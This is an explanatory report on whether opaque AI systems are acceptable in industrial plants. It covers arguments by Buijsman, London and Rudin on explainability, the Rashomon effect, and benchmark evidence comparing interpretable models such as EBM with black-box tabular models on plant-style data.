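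Suppose an inspector classifies 100 castings as good or defective and gets 80 right, while a camera system gets 90 right. They agree on 78 castings and are both right about 74 of them. On the other 22, the system is right 16 times and the inspector 6 times. If she always chose the correct answer when they disagreed, she would get 96 right. If she accepts only 2 of the system's 16 corrections but follows 4 of its 6 mistakes, she gets 78 right, two fewer than she would alone.

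People can rely on an AI system too little or too much. The participants who judged hotel reviews trusted their own answers too much, while in another experiment Buijsman cites, recruiters with a very accurate system worked less carefully and did worse than colleagues with a less accurate one. He expects good explanations to help because they make an output easier to check. He admits that most explanation methods have made little difference in such experiments, but notes that they also failed to help people predict what the system would do. He therefore thinks these studies are weak evidence about what would happen if people really understood the system. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves his own prediction based on a handful of studies with explanations designed for the task.

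The reply also covers what happens after a mistake. A person may accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning, which accuracy figures don't show. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed letting people suggest a different rule and testing it against the system's own. Buijsman thinks this would be a useful addition. But if nobody knows what rule the opaque system applies, it is hard to say what the new rule changes or why it is better.

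Developers face a similar difficulty when they try to prevent an error from recurring. Some errors are easy to diagnose from the outputs alone. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, the similarity in shape and colour was an obvious possible cause. Many errors are subtler, and even when developers know the cause, often all they can do is retrain the system on different data. Researchers have begun to trace behaviour to specific parts of a network and change those parts, but the changes can have side effects. Buijsman concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. His argument supports the claim that explanations usually make errors easier to find and fix, but it doesn't show that they are always necessary.

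He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite all these difficulties, outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain. For a plant, the dispute then depends partly on measurement. The owner would have to compare decisions with and without the system over a period long enough to include mistakes and repairs, and a score on test data can't replace that comparison.

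But Buijsman cares about more than outcomes. He agrees with writers such as Seth Lazar, who argues that AI systems create power over people, and that this power must be legitimate even when its owners use it for the common good. A perfectly efficient shift schedule would not meet that requirement if packers had no way to question it.

### Which uses would Buijsman still allow?

Buijsman would give opaque AI a job other than proposing the final decision, and describes three systems that fit:

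- A hospital system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, AI took the place of one of the usual two radiologists. Either the radiologist or the AI could send a woman for more tests, and neither influenced the other. This saved work and detected cancer more reliably.
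- A health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold, and regularly checks a share of them. Employees assess all the others without AI assistance, so a person can explain every refusal.

A maintenance program could work like the sepsis system. It could show the engineer which vibration measurement would best distinguish a damaged diffuser from fouling, instead of naming a fault. She would base her diagnosis on that measurement.

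The insurer's method is harder to transfer. An insurer that pays a bad claim bears most of the loss itself. If a foundry automatically passes castings with high scores, a cracked one may end up in someone's brakes. It would be safer to automate rejection, where a mistake wastes metal, and have inspectors look at everything the camera passes. But most castings are good, so this would save the inspectors little time.

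None of these roles suits a controller that moves valves every few minutes, so its owner has to rely on its track record, much as a doctor does with lithium.

### How well does the medical analogy fit a plant?

London himself contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can explain why a bridge will carry its load. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) quotes Elizabeth Holm's similar point that an engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict that a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction in physical terms.

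Industrial plants fall in between. Engineers at Salem understand how a condenser transfers heat, but they can't calculate from first principles how much grass the river will carry next week. London's argument applies fairly well to a model that predicts fouling, but it is much weaker for a controller that overheats a reactor, because engineers know what happens inside the reactor and can reasonably ask why the controller didn't account for it.

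Plants also change faster than patients. A drug that worked in last year's trial will probably work this year, since human bodies are much the same. A plant may have new raw material, a replaced sensor and worn moulds, and its controller may have retrained itself overnight. London wants hospitals to keep checking systems after they install them, and a plant could do this too. Checking would show that performance had fallen, but not how to fix it. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls correct answers without a theory to explain them "intellectual debt", and warns in Slashdot's *Will Machine Learning Build Up Dangerous 'Intellectual Debt'?* that people often never work out the theory later. A plant would have to work it out after the controller had stopped working and the operators who used to run the column by hand had retired.

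Medical trials are trusted in large part because they assign treatments at random, which tends to even out other differences between the groups. The evidence for industrial systems is usually weaker. VIPER's published test had four cases, and a change in a plant's steam use after it installs a controller may be due to the weather. For some purposes, engineers could run a better test than a hospital can. They could toss a coin each morning to decide which of two controllers runs the chillers, which would compare both controllers on the same machines. This works for energy use, which shows up within a day, but works badly for slow damage such as corrosion, which carries over from one controller's days to the other's.

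Rare accidents are the hardest risk to assess from a track record. Suppose accidents happen independently, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5% when T is about 3/r, so a plant needs about 3/r years without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below r. Showing that a controller causes less than one explosion per century would take about 300 years without an explosion. Three hundred identical plants could do it in one year, but real plants differ, and an update to the controller would restart the count.

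A system's ordinary results can look excellent even when rare failures outweigh its benefits. A controller might save $400,000 of energy a year but cause an explosion costing $60 million once a century on average. The expected loss from explosions would be $600,000 a year, so the plant would be better off without the controller. A two-year trial would record the full savings and have a 98% chance of recording no explosion.

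An explanation of the controller's everyday decisions might not reveal this danger either. Plants usually guard against such hazards with an independent device, for example one that closes the feed valve when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller does. Engineers can test the device directly by raising the pressure signal and checking that the valve closes. Such a device makes an opaque controller safer to use, but only against hazards that someone has foreseen.

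## Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

London's objection to requiring interpretable models would be much weaker if these models could be as accurate as black boxes. Writers on machine learning often assume that they can't be.

### Where the claim comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known early version of the claim in a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistical modelling. One culture assumes that a particular kind of process produced the data, such as a straight line plus random error, and uses the fitted model to learn about that process. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts. Breiman belonged to the second culture and thought that simple, readable models are generally not the best predictors. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and his own random forests F for interpretability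 and A+ for prediction.

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart in its call for proposals for its explainable AI programme that showed more explainable models as less accurate. Neural networks are at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. It therefore illustrates an assumption and isn't evidence for it. Rudin also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

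### What is certain

Part of the claim is a mathematical fact. Let F1 be the class of all five-rule lists and F2 the class of all decision trees. Any rule list can be redrawn as a tree, so F2 contains F1. If L(f) is the error rate of a model f on all the cases it could ever meet, then

lowest L(f) in F2 ≤ lowest L(f) in F1

because the best rule list is itself one of the trees. With unlimited data and computing power, an engineer could find the best model in each class, and the rule list would never win.

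An interpretable model could be as accurate as a more complex one. If a pump fouls exactly when two readings pass their limits, a short rule list is as accurate as any tree. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They contrast this with a theorem showing that two common statistical measures of fairness are incompatible. They argue that a similar proof would be difficult for accuracy and interpretability because accuracy has a narrow definition, while interpretability is vague and depends on the context.

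### When the smaller class wins

Engineers have a limited number of noisy records, and a larger class of models gives them more ways to fit the noise. Suppose an engineer wants to predict the bearing temperatures of 20 similar pumps. The pumps' true averages typically differ from the overall average by 1°C, and single readings scatter around each pump's average by 5°C. The engineer can use one common average for all the pumps or a separate average for each. The second class of models contains the first, since the 20 averages could all be equal.

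With 10 readings per pump, the separate averages have an expected squared error of 25/10 = 2.5, on top of the unpredictable scatter. The common average ignores the differences between pumps, which adds 1 to its error, but it uses all 200 readings, so chance adds only 25/200 = 0.125. The simpler model is therefore more accurate, with an error of 1.125. With 100 readings per pump, it is less accurate, with an error of about 1.01 compared with 0.25 for the separate averages.

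The separate averages did badly on the small sample because of overfitting, which is learning chance patterns that won't recur. Choosing a simpler class of model is one protection. The engineer could also move each pump's average part of the way towards the common one, which would beat both models. Developers of large models use similar safeguards, so a large neural network has not necessarily overfitted.

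### Many models that are almost as good

Breiman also noted in his paper that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. His critics now use this idea, which he called the Rashomon effect after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study the set of near-best models, or Rashomon set:

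R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

Here L̂(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in class F with the lowest average error, and θ is the extra error allowed. If the best model misclassifies 4% of castings and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 5%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set.

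A larger set of near-best models is more likely to include a simple one. Suppose a share r of all models in a class is near-best, and k simple models are scattered through the class at random. The chance that no simple model is near-best is about (1 − r)^k. If r is 1%, this chance is 37% for 100 simple models and 0.5% for 526. Semenova and colleagues also allow for the chance that the training data are unrepresentative. They calculate that, for a class of 100,000 models with r at 1%, 526 simple models are enough to be 99% sure that the best simple model performs close to the best model in the class. If r is 0.1%, it takes 5,156.

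In practice, simple models aren't scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. They reach a similar conclusion under more natural conditions, the main one being that every model in the larger class has a simple model close to it. But the guarantee depends on errors on all future data, so nobody can check in advance that it holds.

They suggest checking indirectly by running several standard methods first. If these perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. Engineers at Salem could try this with VIPER's three models, though they would need far more than four test cases.

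Semenova and colleagues also tested increasingly deep decision trees, or polynomials of increasingly high degree, on 52 public datasets. Every time, the lowest training error fell and then levelled off as complexity increased, while the share of near-best models shrank. The experiment compared simple and complex models of the same type, so it can't show that a small tree would match a neural network.

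*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that simpler classes tend to have a larger share of near-best models (the Rashomon ratio) because, as a class grows, the total number of models rises faster than the number of good ones. It also links large Rashomon ratios to noisy data, which lead practitioners to choose simpler classes. A plant with unreliable sensors may therefore lose little accuracy by using a simple model, although the noise makes every model less accurate.

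### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One reason is that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful to the model they explain. The other is that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models when the data have meaningful columns, such as age or temperature. She thinks this may be because such data often have a large Rashomon set, meaning that many different models fit them about equally well, and some of those models may be interpretable.

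Her main industrial example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and data on cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing the data. A chart that compares methods on one fixed dataset would not show this gain. The team's most accurate models were sparse, meaning they used few inputs. However, this is a single project, and engineers may also find mistakes in data by examining a black box with post-hoc methods.

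Rudin also thinks the belief in a trade-off discourages people from looking for interpretable models. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues built an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

Even when an interpretable model is less accurate, the cause may be the algorithm used to build it. Older algorithms build a decision tree one split at a time and never reconsider the tree as a whole. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. If an engineer tries one of these algorithms and gets a large, inaccurate tree, a small, accurate one may still exist.

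Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. According to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Few suppliers could meet that standard, because failing to find such an interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists.

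Her weaker proposal is more practical. Anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A plant buying a defect detector could then see how much accuracy the black box adds. But the supplier would have little reason to build a good interpretable model, so the buyer might do better to pay someone else to build one.

### What the Rashomon argument leaves out

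Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reject both the unqualified claim that there is a trade-off and its denial. They object that Rudin hasn't shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. Semenova and colleagues partly answer this with theorems that give conditions under which a simple model must exist. But the objection still applies to a plant, because it can't verify those conditions for its own data.

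A good simple model can be hard to find even when we know one exists. Crook and colleagues note that finding the best decision tree is computationally hard, with no guarantee of an answer in reasonable time. Rudin accepts that such problems are hard in general but reports that one algorithm found the best rule list for a criminal-justice dataset in under a minute. Crook and colleagues also note that an accurate tree may be too large to read.

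The two sides also disagree about "hidden patterns", complex combinations of inputs that help a model predict. Rudin thinks an interpretable model might be able to use any pattern that a black box can. Crook and colleagues doubt this because researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image and language tasks, with poor results, before neural networks learned better ones from data. People may recognise a scratch on a casting immediately but be unable to define it in pixels. This is a good reason to expect a trade-off for camera systems. It is a weaker reason for pump records, since engineers chose to measure bearing temperature and motor current because they knew what these readings meant.

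The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she has never come across one. Crook and colleagues claim only that a trade-off exists for some real tasks.

Even when an interpretable model is less accurate, the choice between accuracy and interpretability can be easy. Grote and Buchholz give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, so for now accuracy clearly matters more than interpretability. A rubber manufacturer that tests every new recipe in its laboratory before production could take the same view of a network that suggests recipes.

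### Paying in specialist work

Crook and colleagues propose adding development time to the trade-off between explainability and performance. A team with a fixed amount of time may have to give up some explainability to improve performance, but with more time it may be able to improve both.

Suppose a team has two weeks to build a fault detector, and gets 95% accuracy from a neural network but 91% from an additive model. The team then spends three months working with the maintenance staff, who suggest combining certain readings, and the additive model also reaches 95%. A comparison after two weeks would have shown a trade-off that later disappeared. Crook and colleagues would also ask how well the team could have explained the neural network by spending those three months on it instead, and they criticise Rudin for leaving this kind of question out of her comparison.

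In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise her argument and describe a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency. By efficiency they mean the specialist work needed to set up the model, since matching a black box's accuracy with an interpretable model takes considerable knowledge of the subject. In black hole imaging, specialists already can't keep up with the data. The Event Horizon Telescope team published its first image of a black hole in 2019, using data from 2017, but an image of the same object from 2018 data appeared only in 2024.

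Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can rely on opaque methods for repeat observations if they use varied training data, keep track of possible biases, and first test the method on objects they have already studied by other means. A plant could apply the same conditions to a pump monitor. But Doboszewski and Elder also describe astronomy as a socially low-stakes field, where a biased result is unlikely to cause serious harm, and that is not true of a reactor.

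Rudin agrees that interpretable models can take much more work and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them, but argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model costs more than the analysts' time. Most of the specialist work comes at the start, although engineers have to repeat some of it when equipment changes, whereas a loss of accuracy affects a plant for as long as it uses the model. Buildings can also share the expense. If an additive model for chillers takes $200,000 of work, that is a lot for one building, but forty buildings that can use the same model would pay only $5,000 each.

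### How the measure changes the price

Nobody can say how much accuracy interpretability costs without first deciding how to measure interpretability. The simplest measure is size. Rudin describes algorithms that look for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of error one would accept to remove a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point.

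Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, argue that size isn't enough, because people read a model one piece at a time and the first pieces should already make sense. They therefore describe a model as a series of steps, each making one simple change, and give the series a score:

score = γ × c1 + γ² × c2 + ... + γ^K × cK

Here c1 is the error after the first step, cK is the error of the finished model, and γ is a positive number that sets how much the later steps count. A lower score means a more interpretable series. The price of interpretability is the trade-off between this score and the error of the finished model.

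In one example, a model estimates a child's age from height and weight. The most accurate version has a squared error of 0.25, but its height term alone has an error of 1.13. If the modeller instead first makes the height term as accurate as possible on its own, that term has an error of 0.42, and adding weight reduces it to 0.39.

With γ = 1, the most accurate version scores 1.38 and the step-by-step version 0.81, where lower means more interpretable. Choosing the step-by-step version therefore adds 0.14 to the final error. With γ = 10, the scores are 36.3 and 43.2, so the most accurate version is also the more interpretable one, and choosing it adds no error. The data and the two models are the same in both cases.

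A low γ would suit a maintenance engineer who looks at the most important reading first and may not get to the others. An inspector who checks the whole model before approving it cares less about whether the first term makes sense alone, so a higher γ would be better.

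## How large is the accuracy gap on sensor and process records?

Sensor readings and process records are usually tabular data, meaning rows and columns. Researchers have compared the accuracy of interpretable models and black boxes on the same tabular datasets many times. Comparisons published up to 2024 found no consistent winner. Newer black boxes have since become more accurate than the best interpretable models, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

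In the recent comparisons, the interpretable model that does best is usually the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, a modern kind of additive model.

### How an EBM learns its curves

Like the additive model for pump faults, an EBM adds one curve per input to a starting level, but it learns the curves by boosting. Boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Each tree in an EBM uses only one input, whereas a tree in LightGBM, a popular boosted model, can combine several, and nobody can follow the sum of hundreds of such trees.

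Suppose a rubber plant wants to predict the strength of its batches from curing temperature and curing time (the numbers are invented):

1. The program starts from the average strength, 20 megapascals (MPa), and calculates how far each batch is from it.
2. It fits a small tree to these differences, using temperature alone. The tree finds that the third of the batches cured below 150°C are 2 MPa weaker than average, and the rest are 1 MPa stronger.
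3. It applies only a tenth of this correction, so the temperature curve now stands at −0.2 below 150°C and +0.1 above.
4. It recalculates the differences and fits the next tree using curing time alone.
5. It goes round the inputs like this many times, often thousands.

At the end, the program adds up all the temperature trees to get one temperature curve, and does the same for curing time. The small steps matter when inputs are correlated. If the plant tends to cure hot batches for longer, a full-sized first correction for temperature would include part of the effect of curing time.

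Separate curves still can't show that a long cure harms only the hot batches, so an EBM can also include a limited number of pairs of inputs. The program looks for the pairs that would remove most of the remaining error, fits small trees that use both inputs, and plots each pair as a heat map. Leaving the pairs out can change the result of a comparison. In one earlier study, a rival additive model called IGANN beat EBM on some kinds of data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, usually found EBM ahead. They attributed the difference to the earlier study's setting the number of pairs to zero.

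An EBM is harder to read when it has more inputs. An engineer can check two curves and a heat map in a few minutes. An EBM given the 50 sensor values that the chiller controller used would have 50 curves, and could also include heat maps for any of the 1,225 possible pairs of inputs.

### Comparisons that found little or no gap

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Careless tuning is unlikely to explain this result, because they used 68,500 runs to search for good settings for every model. Like Rudin's claim, their conclusion is that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, so black boxes could still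 be a little more accurate on average.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) provides much more evidence. It reviews 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on the same real data, covering 430 datasets in all. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were more interested in a third model.

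Since such verdicts are subjective, Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported errors by dividing the additive model's error by the neural network's. If the additive model's error is 2.2°C and the neural network's is 2.0°C, the ratio is 1.1. Because the ratio has no units, it can be compared with ratios from studies that measured river flow or fish stocks. Across the three most common measures of accuracy, they found no consistent advantage for either model.

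Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets. On one measure, they had a slight lead on datasets with at least 2,800 rows, but the lead was no longer statistically significant by 2015. Additive models led on small datasets until about 2017. A plant that logs its sensors once a minute collects 2,800 rows in two days, so most plants' datasets would count as large, although readings taken a minute apart repeat much of the same information.

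The review is a limited guide for a plant today because most of its neural networks were tiny and its search for papers ended in November 2024, before the strongest current models existed. Among the networks with a reported depth, 70% had a single hidden layer, and the median network had only 21 adjustable parameters outside its input layer.

The results also varied a lot between research teams. After Doohan and colleagues allowed for dataset size and similar factors, differences between papers accounted for about three quarters of the remaining variation on one measure and 97% on another. Two teams with similar data could reach opposite conclusions, perhaps because one prepared its data or tuned its models more carefully. In the 35 papers from engineering, mathematics and computer science, the fields closest to industrial use, none of the recorded characteristics reliably predicted which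 model would perform better.

### Which interpretable models do best, and how long do they take?

Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Their results show which methods are worth trying first once a plant has decided on an interpretable model. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show the accuracy gap between them and interpretable ones.

On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, such as a temperature, EBM had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was close behind, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Its formulas also appeal to engineers, who can compare them with the equations they already use. Symbolic regression did worse on larger datasets, apparently because its strong bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns.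 Plain linear models ranked near the bottom.

On the other 79 datasets, the task was a yes-or-no classification, such as faulty or healthy. EBM was also slightly ahead here, but the other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among them. They also tried to predict the best method from a dataset's size, noise and other properties. This worked fairly well when the task was to predict a number, but hardly at all for classification. An engineer who wants to detect faults therefore has little choice but to try several methods.

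The study also measured computing time. One method, a decision-tree algorithm of the kind Rudin recommends, searches for the best small tree as a whole. Its trees were much smaller than an ordinary algorithm's and about as accurate, but took roughly 100 times longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax". The extra time would matter little to most plants, since each final model had a limit of five minutes on a single processor core, but it would matter more to someone who retrains thousands of models every night.

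### How black boxes pulled ahead

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for tabular models, and add new models as they appear. They went through 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, dropping duplicates, artificial data and tasks that weren't real prediction problems. They agreed with EBM's developers on which settings to try, so the comparison was fair to EBM.

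The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model gains points for beating another on a dataset, and only differences between ratings have a meaning. If model A is d points ahead of model B, then

expected share of datasets on which A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reports model ratings as of 10 June 2026, on a scale where a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. EBM had 1,272 points, LightGBM had 1,433, and a newer model called TabPFN-3 had 1,673. LightGBM's lead of 161 points over EBM means it should beat EBM on about 72% of datasets. TabPFN-3 leads EBM by 401 points and should beat it on about 91%.

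TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a new type of large neural network that its developers train once, in advance. The first widely known version of TabPFN learned from about 100 million artificial datasets. A plant gives the network its past records and their outcomes along with a new reading, and the network returns a prediction in a single pass, without retraining. Developers call this in-context learning. The model is a black box because each prediction depends on millions of fixed weights and the whole table of past records.

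These models also weaken the case for additive models on small datasets, where additive models were at their best in Doohan and colleagues' review. On the 36 smaller datasets in the leaderboard, TabPFN-3 was 253 points ahead of LightGBM. It can do well with few local records because it has already learned typical patterns from many other tables.

EBM has fallen further behind only the top-rated models. In the leaderboard result files that Lennart Purucker published in mid-2025 (*New LBs*), the best single model, a neural network called RealMLP, led EBM by 272 points. A year later, TabPFN-3 led it by 401. LightGBM's lead was 234 points in mid-2025 and is smaller now. Ratings shift whenever new models join, so a change of this size may mean little, but there is no sign that boosted trees are pulling further ahead of EBM.

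EBM also outranks some black-box models that plants already use. In June 2026 it was 101 points ahead of a tuned random forest, enough to beat it on about 64% of datasets. One of VIPER's three models at Salem is a random forest, and an EBM would be a reasonable candidate to replace it.

Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* ranks 13 models on 19 datasets, and two recent foundation models, LimiX-2 and TabPFN-3.5, place first and third. It also ranks logistic regression, one of the simplest models, above the boosted-tree model XGBoost, whereas XGBoost leads logistic regression by more than 400 points on the TabArena leaderboard. Such a large disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single ranking.

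### How much more error does an EBM make?

A win rate measures how often one model beats another, not by how much. If TabPFN-3 predicted every temperature with 0.01°C less error than EBM, it would win on every dataset, but the difference would be too small to matter in running a plant.

The result files from mid-2025 include improvability, a measure of the gap's size. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, a documentation page for ranking software, defines it as the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each dataset. For a predicted number, the error is the root mean squared error, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the chance that the model scores a random healthy case above a random faulty one. The table shows improvability with every model tuned.

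| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification tasks | 13 tasks predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 8.6% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| EBM | 14.6% | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| Random forest | 15.1% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 30.8% | 29.2% | 35.4% |

An EBM would have had to reduce its error by 14.6% on average to match the best entry. That overstates the accuracy a plant would lose by choosing EBM, because the best entry differs between datasets and nobody knows in advance which it will be. A comparison with one particular black box is fairer. If LightGBM needs a reduction of 8.6% to match the best entry, EBM's error is about 7% higher than LightGBM's (0.914/0.854 = 1.07). This is only an estimate, because averages of percentages don't convert exactly.

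By the same measure, EBM's error is about 6% higher than LightGBM's in classification and 10% higher in predicting a number. An interpretable model therefore seems to lose more accuracy when predicting the thickness of a coating than when identifying whether a pump is faulty, although this is based on only 13 datasets.

The gap also varies widely between datasets. EBM was within 8.6% of the best entry on half of the 51 datasets, but it was far behind on a few, which makes the average gap much higher. On one dataset, an EBM with default settings beat every other entry. This is roughly what we would expect from the Rashomon argument, with a good interpretable model available for many datasets but not all.

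How much a 10% larger error matters depends on the tolerance of the process. Suppose a forge uses a model to predict the temperature of its steel rods, and the errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10°C for LightGBM and 11°C for an EBM. If the process can tolerate an error of 20°C, LightGBM exceeds the limit for 4.6% of rods and the EBM for 6.9%, or 1.5 times as many. If it can tolerate 40°C, both models exceed the limit for fewer than 3 rods in 10,000, so the accuracy gap matters little.

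The tuned entries in these files are also averages of several models, which affects how readable the EBM is. When the outcome is a number, an engineer can average the curves of several EBMs into one set that gives exactly the same predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, the averaged curves only approximate the predictions if the software averages probabilities, because the curves add up on the log-odds scale. A plant that insists on one tuned EBM loses very little accuracy, since that entry needed an error cut of 15.3%.

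### What tuning costs

Tuning is the slow part of building an EBM. On the June 2026 leaderboard, the full search, which tries about 200 settings, took around 2,930 seconds per 1,000 rows for EBM and 417 for LightGBM. TabPFN-3 needed about 5 seconds because it has no settings to search, but it ran on a graphics processor, unlike the other two.

A plant can avoid most of this work by using default settings. In the mid-2025 files, an EBM trained this way took about 5 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with 2 seconds for LightGBM. Its average distance from the best entry rose only from 14.6% to 16.2%. Once trained, even the averaged EBM took less than half a second to make 1,000 predictions on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for the modest computers on many factory floors.

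### Can a foundation model be made readable?

If foundation models are the most accurate, one solution would be to make them easier to read. KernelICL, a method from 2026, makes the last step of such a model readable. Kernel methods in general predict an outcome by comparing the new case with past ones:

prediction = w1 × y1 + w2 × y2 + ... + wn × yn

Here each y is the outcome of a past record, and each w is a weight that increases with the record's similarity to the new case. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a pump's new readings resemble three past records with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two pumps had a diffuser fault (y = 1) and the third did not (y = 0), so the predicted chance of that fault is 0.8. The maintenance engineer can look up all three records, read what the fitters found, and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

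If the last step works like this, the weights are a faithful account of it, because they do produce the prediction. How the network arrives at the weights remains opaque. It first turns each row of readings into a long list of internal numbers, then measures similarity between those lists. It might treat three pumps as alike because their bearings run hot or because the same miscalibrated sensor served all of them, and the weights would look the same either way.

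Nearest-neighbour prediction, one of the 16 interpretable methods that Billa and colleagues tested, also compares new cases with old ones. It measures similarity directly on the readings, so anyone can check why two pumps count as alike. It is also one of the least accurate methods on the TabArena leaderboard, which suggests that much of a foundation model's advantage may come from its internal comparison, which nobody can read. A list of past records also explains very little if the weight is spread over 5,000 of them.

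Under the definitions used so far, this kind of model is still a black box, although its final step is readable. That step could help an engineer who wants precedents for a diagnosis, but an inspector could not use it to approve the model in advance, as she could with a set of curves.

### Do these results hold in a plant?

Erickson and colleagues limited their first leaderboard to independent and identically distributed (IID) data, so that they could shuffle the rows, train on some and test on the others. Plant records are seldom IID, because filters clog, suppliers change, and a reading at 10:01 is nearly identical to the one at 10:02. If one of those readings is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a flexible model can score well by memorizing the one it was trained on.

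*Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) argues that the right test depends on how the predictions will be used. In its example of card transactions, an investigator looking for past fraud can use a random split, because her unchecked transactions come from the same period as the checked ones. A bank that wants to stop tomorrow's fraud has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A third kind of test keeps all the records from one source together. For example, a company that wants to use its fault detector on a new pump should train it on some pumps and test it on others.

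The team assembled 142 datasets covering all three situations and tested 11 models. Foundation models did best on small datasets with a random split. They remained competitive when the test data came later in time, as long as there were no more than 100,000 training rows. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on very large datasets and whenever the test data came from sources the model had never seen. The result for very large datasets partly reflects practical limits, because two of the three foundation models could not reasonably run on them and the team used the score of a default random forest instead. Some of the authors work for Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN, so the results unfavourable to foundation models are more credible.

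The test on unseen sources is the relevant one for a manufacturer that wants to install one model in forty plants, and in that test the strongest black boxes on the TabArena leaderboard lose their lead. This weakens the case for foundation models in such plants, but it does not show that an interpretable model would do as well, because LightGBM and similar models are also black boxes and EBM was not among the 11 models tested. By August 2026, TabArena had extended its public leaderboard to include non-IID data.

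Billa and colleagues provide a little evidence about how EBM performs under changed conditions. For tasks that predict a number, they removed a quarter of the range of outcomes from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. This is like asking a model to predict the strength of the strongest rubber batches after training it only on weaker ones. EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while ordinary decision trees dropped in the ranking. The test included no black-box models, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy gap grows or shrinks under these conditions.

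There are reasons to expect either. A more flexible model can pick up patterns that hold only for one summer or one supplier, so it can lose more accuracy when conditions change. But EBM is also quite flexible and, like other boosted trees, can't extrapolate. If the hottest bearing in the records was at 108°F, the model's temperature curve is flat above that point. An engineer can at least see this on the plot and decide not to trust the model for a bearing at 120°F.

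A plant's engineers can measure the gap on their own records in a few days by training an EBM, LightGBM and a foundation model on data up to a cutoff date, then testing them on later data. If they also plan to use the model on new machines, they can leave some machines out of the training data and test on those.

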